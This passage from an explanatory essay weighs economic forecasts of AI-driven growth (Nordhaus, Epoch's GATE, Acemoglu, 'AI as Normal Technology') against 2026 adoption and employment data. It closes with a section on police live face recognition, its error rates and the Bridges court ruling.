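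Nordhaus extends the two trends that passed his tests along straight lines, which puts the singularity at least about a century away. But in his own model capital's share rises faster as growth accelerates, so a straight line drawn early on would give too late a date. Capital's share has continued to rise, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers' share of non-farm business income was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947.

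A more serious difficulty is that the elasticity comes from a period when computers could do only parts of most jobs. Nordhaus makes a similar point about aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit. Past data can't show how easily firms would replace workers with a machine that didn't yet exist.

### Explosive growth, small gains and normal technology

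Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models what happens if such machines arrive. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which raise effective compute. More effective compute automates a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The tasks are hard to substitute for each other, as in the house survey, so scarce human work limits growth at first. But the model assumes that enough compute eventually automates every task. The supply of workers then no longer limits growth, because profits from existing machine workers can pay for more of them.

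If a machine worker cost $50,000 and earned $15,000 a year after running costs and wear, an owner who reinvested all the earnings would expand the machine workforce by 30% a year. Growth at that rate is many times faster than any large economy has sustained. GATE also assumes that a planner who foresees the returns makes the investment decisions, whereas real investors don't know whether full automation is possible and may hold back.

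Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gets a tiny number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by considering only tasks that AI could already affect. He takes 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, expects firms to find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and estimates cost savings of about 15%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.7%

That is the total gain in productivity over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He lowers the ten-year figure to just over 0.5% because the experiments that measured the savings covered tasks that are fairly easy to learn.

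The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated what share of the visual work that machines could do would be worth the cost of building a system to do it. The figure therefore depends partly on that cost, which has been falling. If firms automated every exposed task, Acemoglu's formula would give 3%. A much higher result would require changing the 20%, or allowing AI to create new products and speed up research, which the formula leaves out. His estimate is reasonable for the AI of 2023, but like Cotra, he applied a rate from image recognition too widely.

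AI researchers tend to assume that AGI will arrive, while most economists assume gradual gains from models like those they have already seen. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the range in published growth forecasts to this difference.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), disagree with the explosive forecasts for another reason. They think AI's abilities may improve quickly while its effects take decades, because companies have to find uses for it, reorganise around it and satisfy regulators. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since they had to redesign their buildings and methods of work. Narayanan and Kapoor still allow for very large effects, since they count electricity as a normal technology, although Genewein and colleagues say their view puts AI on a level with the internet or smartphones. Their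 forecast depends on people and institutions continuing to set the pace, and would fail if AI systems could adapt themselves to the way a company already works.

### What 2026 can test

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to responses to the same Census Bureau question cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would use it by about 2031. Big companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

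MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The pattern looks similar to the one in the house survey. If writing code took 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30%, and making it instant would raise them by 56%. Developers would still have to decide what to build, test it and find users.

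The clearest effect on employment is on people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The exposed jobs include software development, which Frey and Osborne considered safe. Employers can cut hiring long before they dismiss experienced staff, so a gap among beginners could be an early sign of wider losses. It could also stay confined to beginners if employers still need experienced workers to check AI's output.

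We can't use this evidence to choose between Acemoglu's forecast and GATE's. Acemoglu's gain of 0.07% a year is far smaller than the usual variation in productivity, so a single year's data couldn't confirm it. In GATE, explosive growth comes from automating nearly everything, which hasn't happened. Slow adoption and flat profits fit the "normal technology" view best so far, but they would also fit the early years of a faster change, when people still do the scarce parts of most jobs. Data centres also make GDP harder to use as a test, because building them counts as output whether or not the AI inside proves useful.

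Some forecasts are easier to test because they have deadlines. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends in 2033. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit American growth within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends around the middle of 2027. The foundation calculates that even one quarter of growth at a 10% annual rate would be far outside the recent trend, while 5% would prove nothing.

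### Cheap surveillance

Moravec expected cheap robots to serve as "sleepless sentries" and "prescient detectives", and thought this would make people safer. Watching a crowd used to require many people, which limited how much surveillance any government could do. Software that can match faces as well as trained examiners do removes much of that limit, even without AGI.

South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times in 2017 and 2018, at football matches, concerts and on shopping streets. The cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and may have scanned 500,000 faces in total. An officer spending ten seconds on each face would have needed about 1,400 hours and had to remember everyone on the list.

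Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it checks so many people. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software in 2023. At one setting, the software recognised 89% of people on a watchlist and raised a false alarm for about one passer-by in 6,000. If 50 of those 500,000 people were on the list, the police would get about 45 correct alerts and 83 false ones.

Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had probably scanned twice, took the force to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that its use of the system had been unlawful. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires clear legal limits on such intrusions, but the rules left officers too free to choose whom to list and where to put the cameras. The force had also not adequately assessed the risks to privacy or properly checked whether the software was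 biased by race or sex. The judges did not ban the technology, and they accepted that the benefits of using it had outweighed the small intrusion on Bridges.

South Wales Police later resumed using it under revised rules. In December 2025 the British government began consulting on a dedicated law for police face recognition, because forces had been relying on their general powers, limited by human rights, data protection and equality law. The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes.
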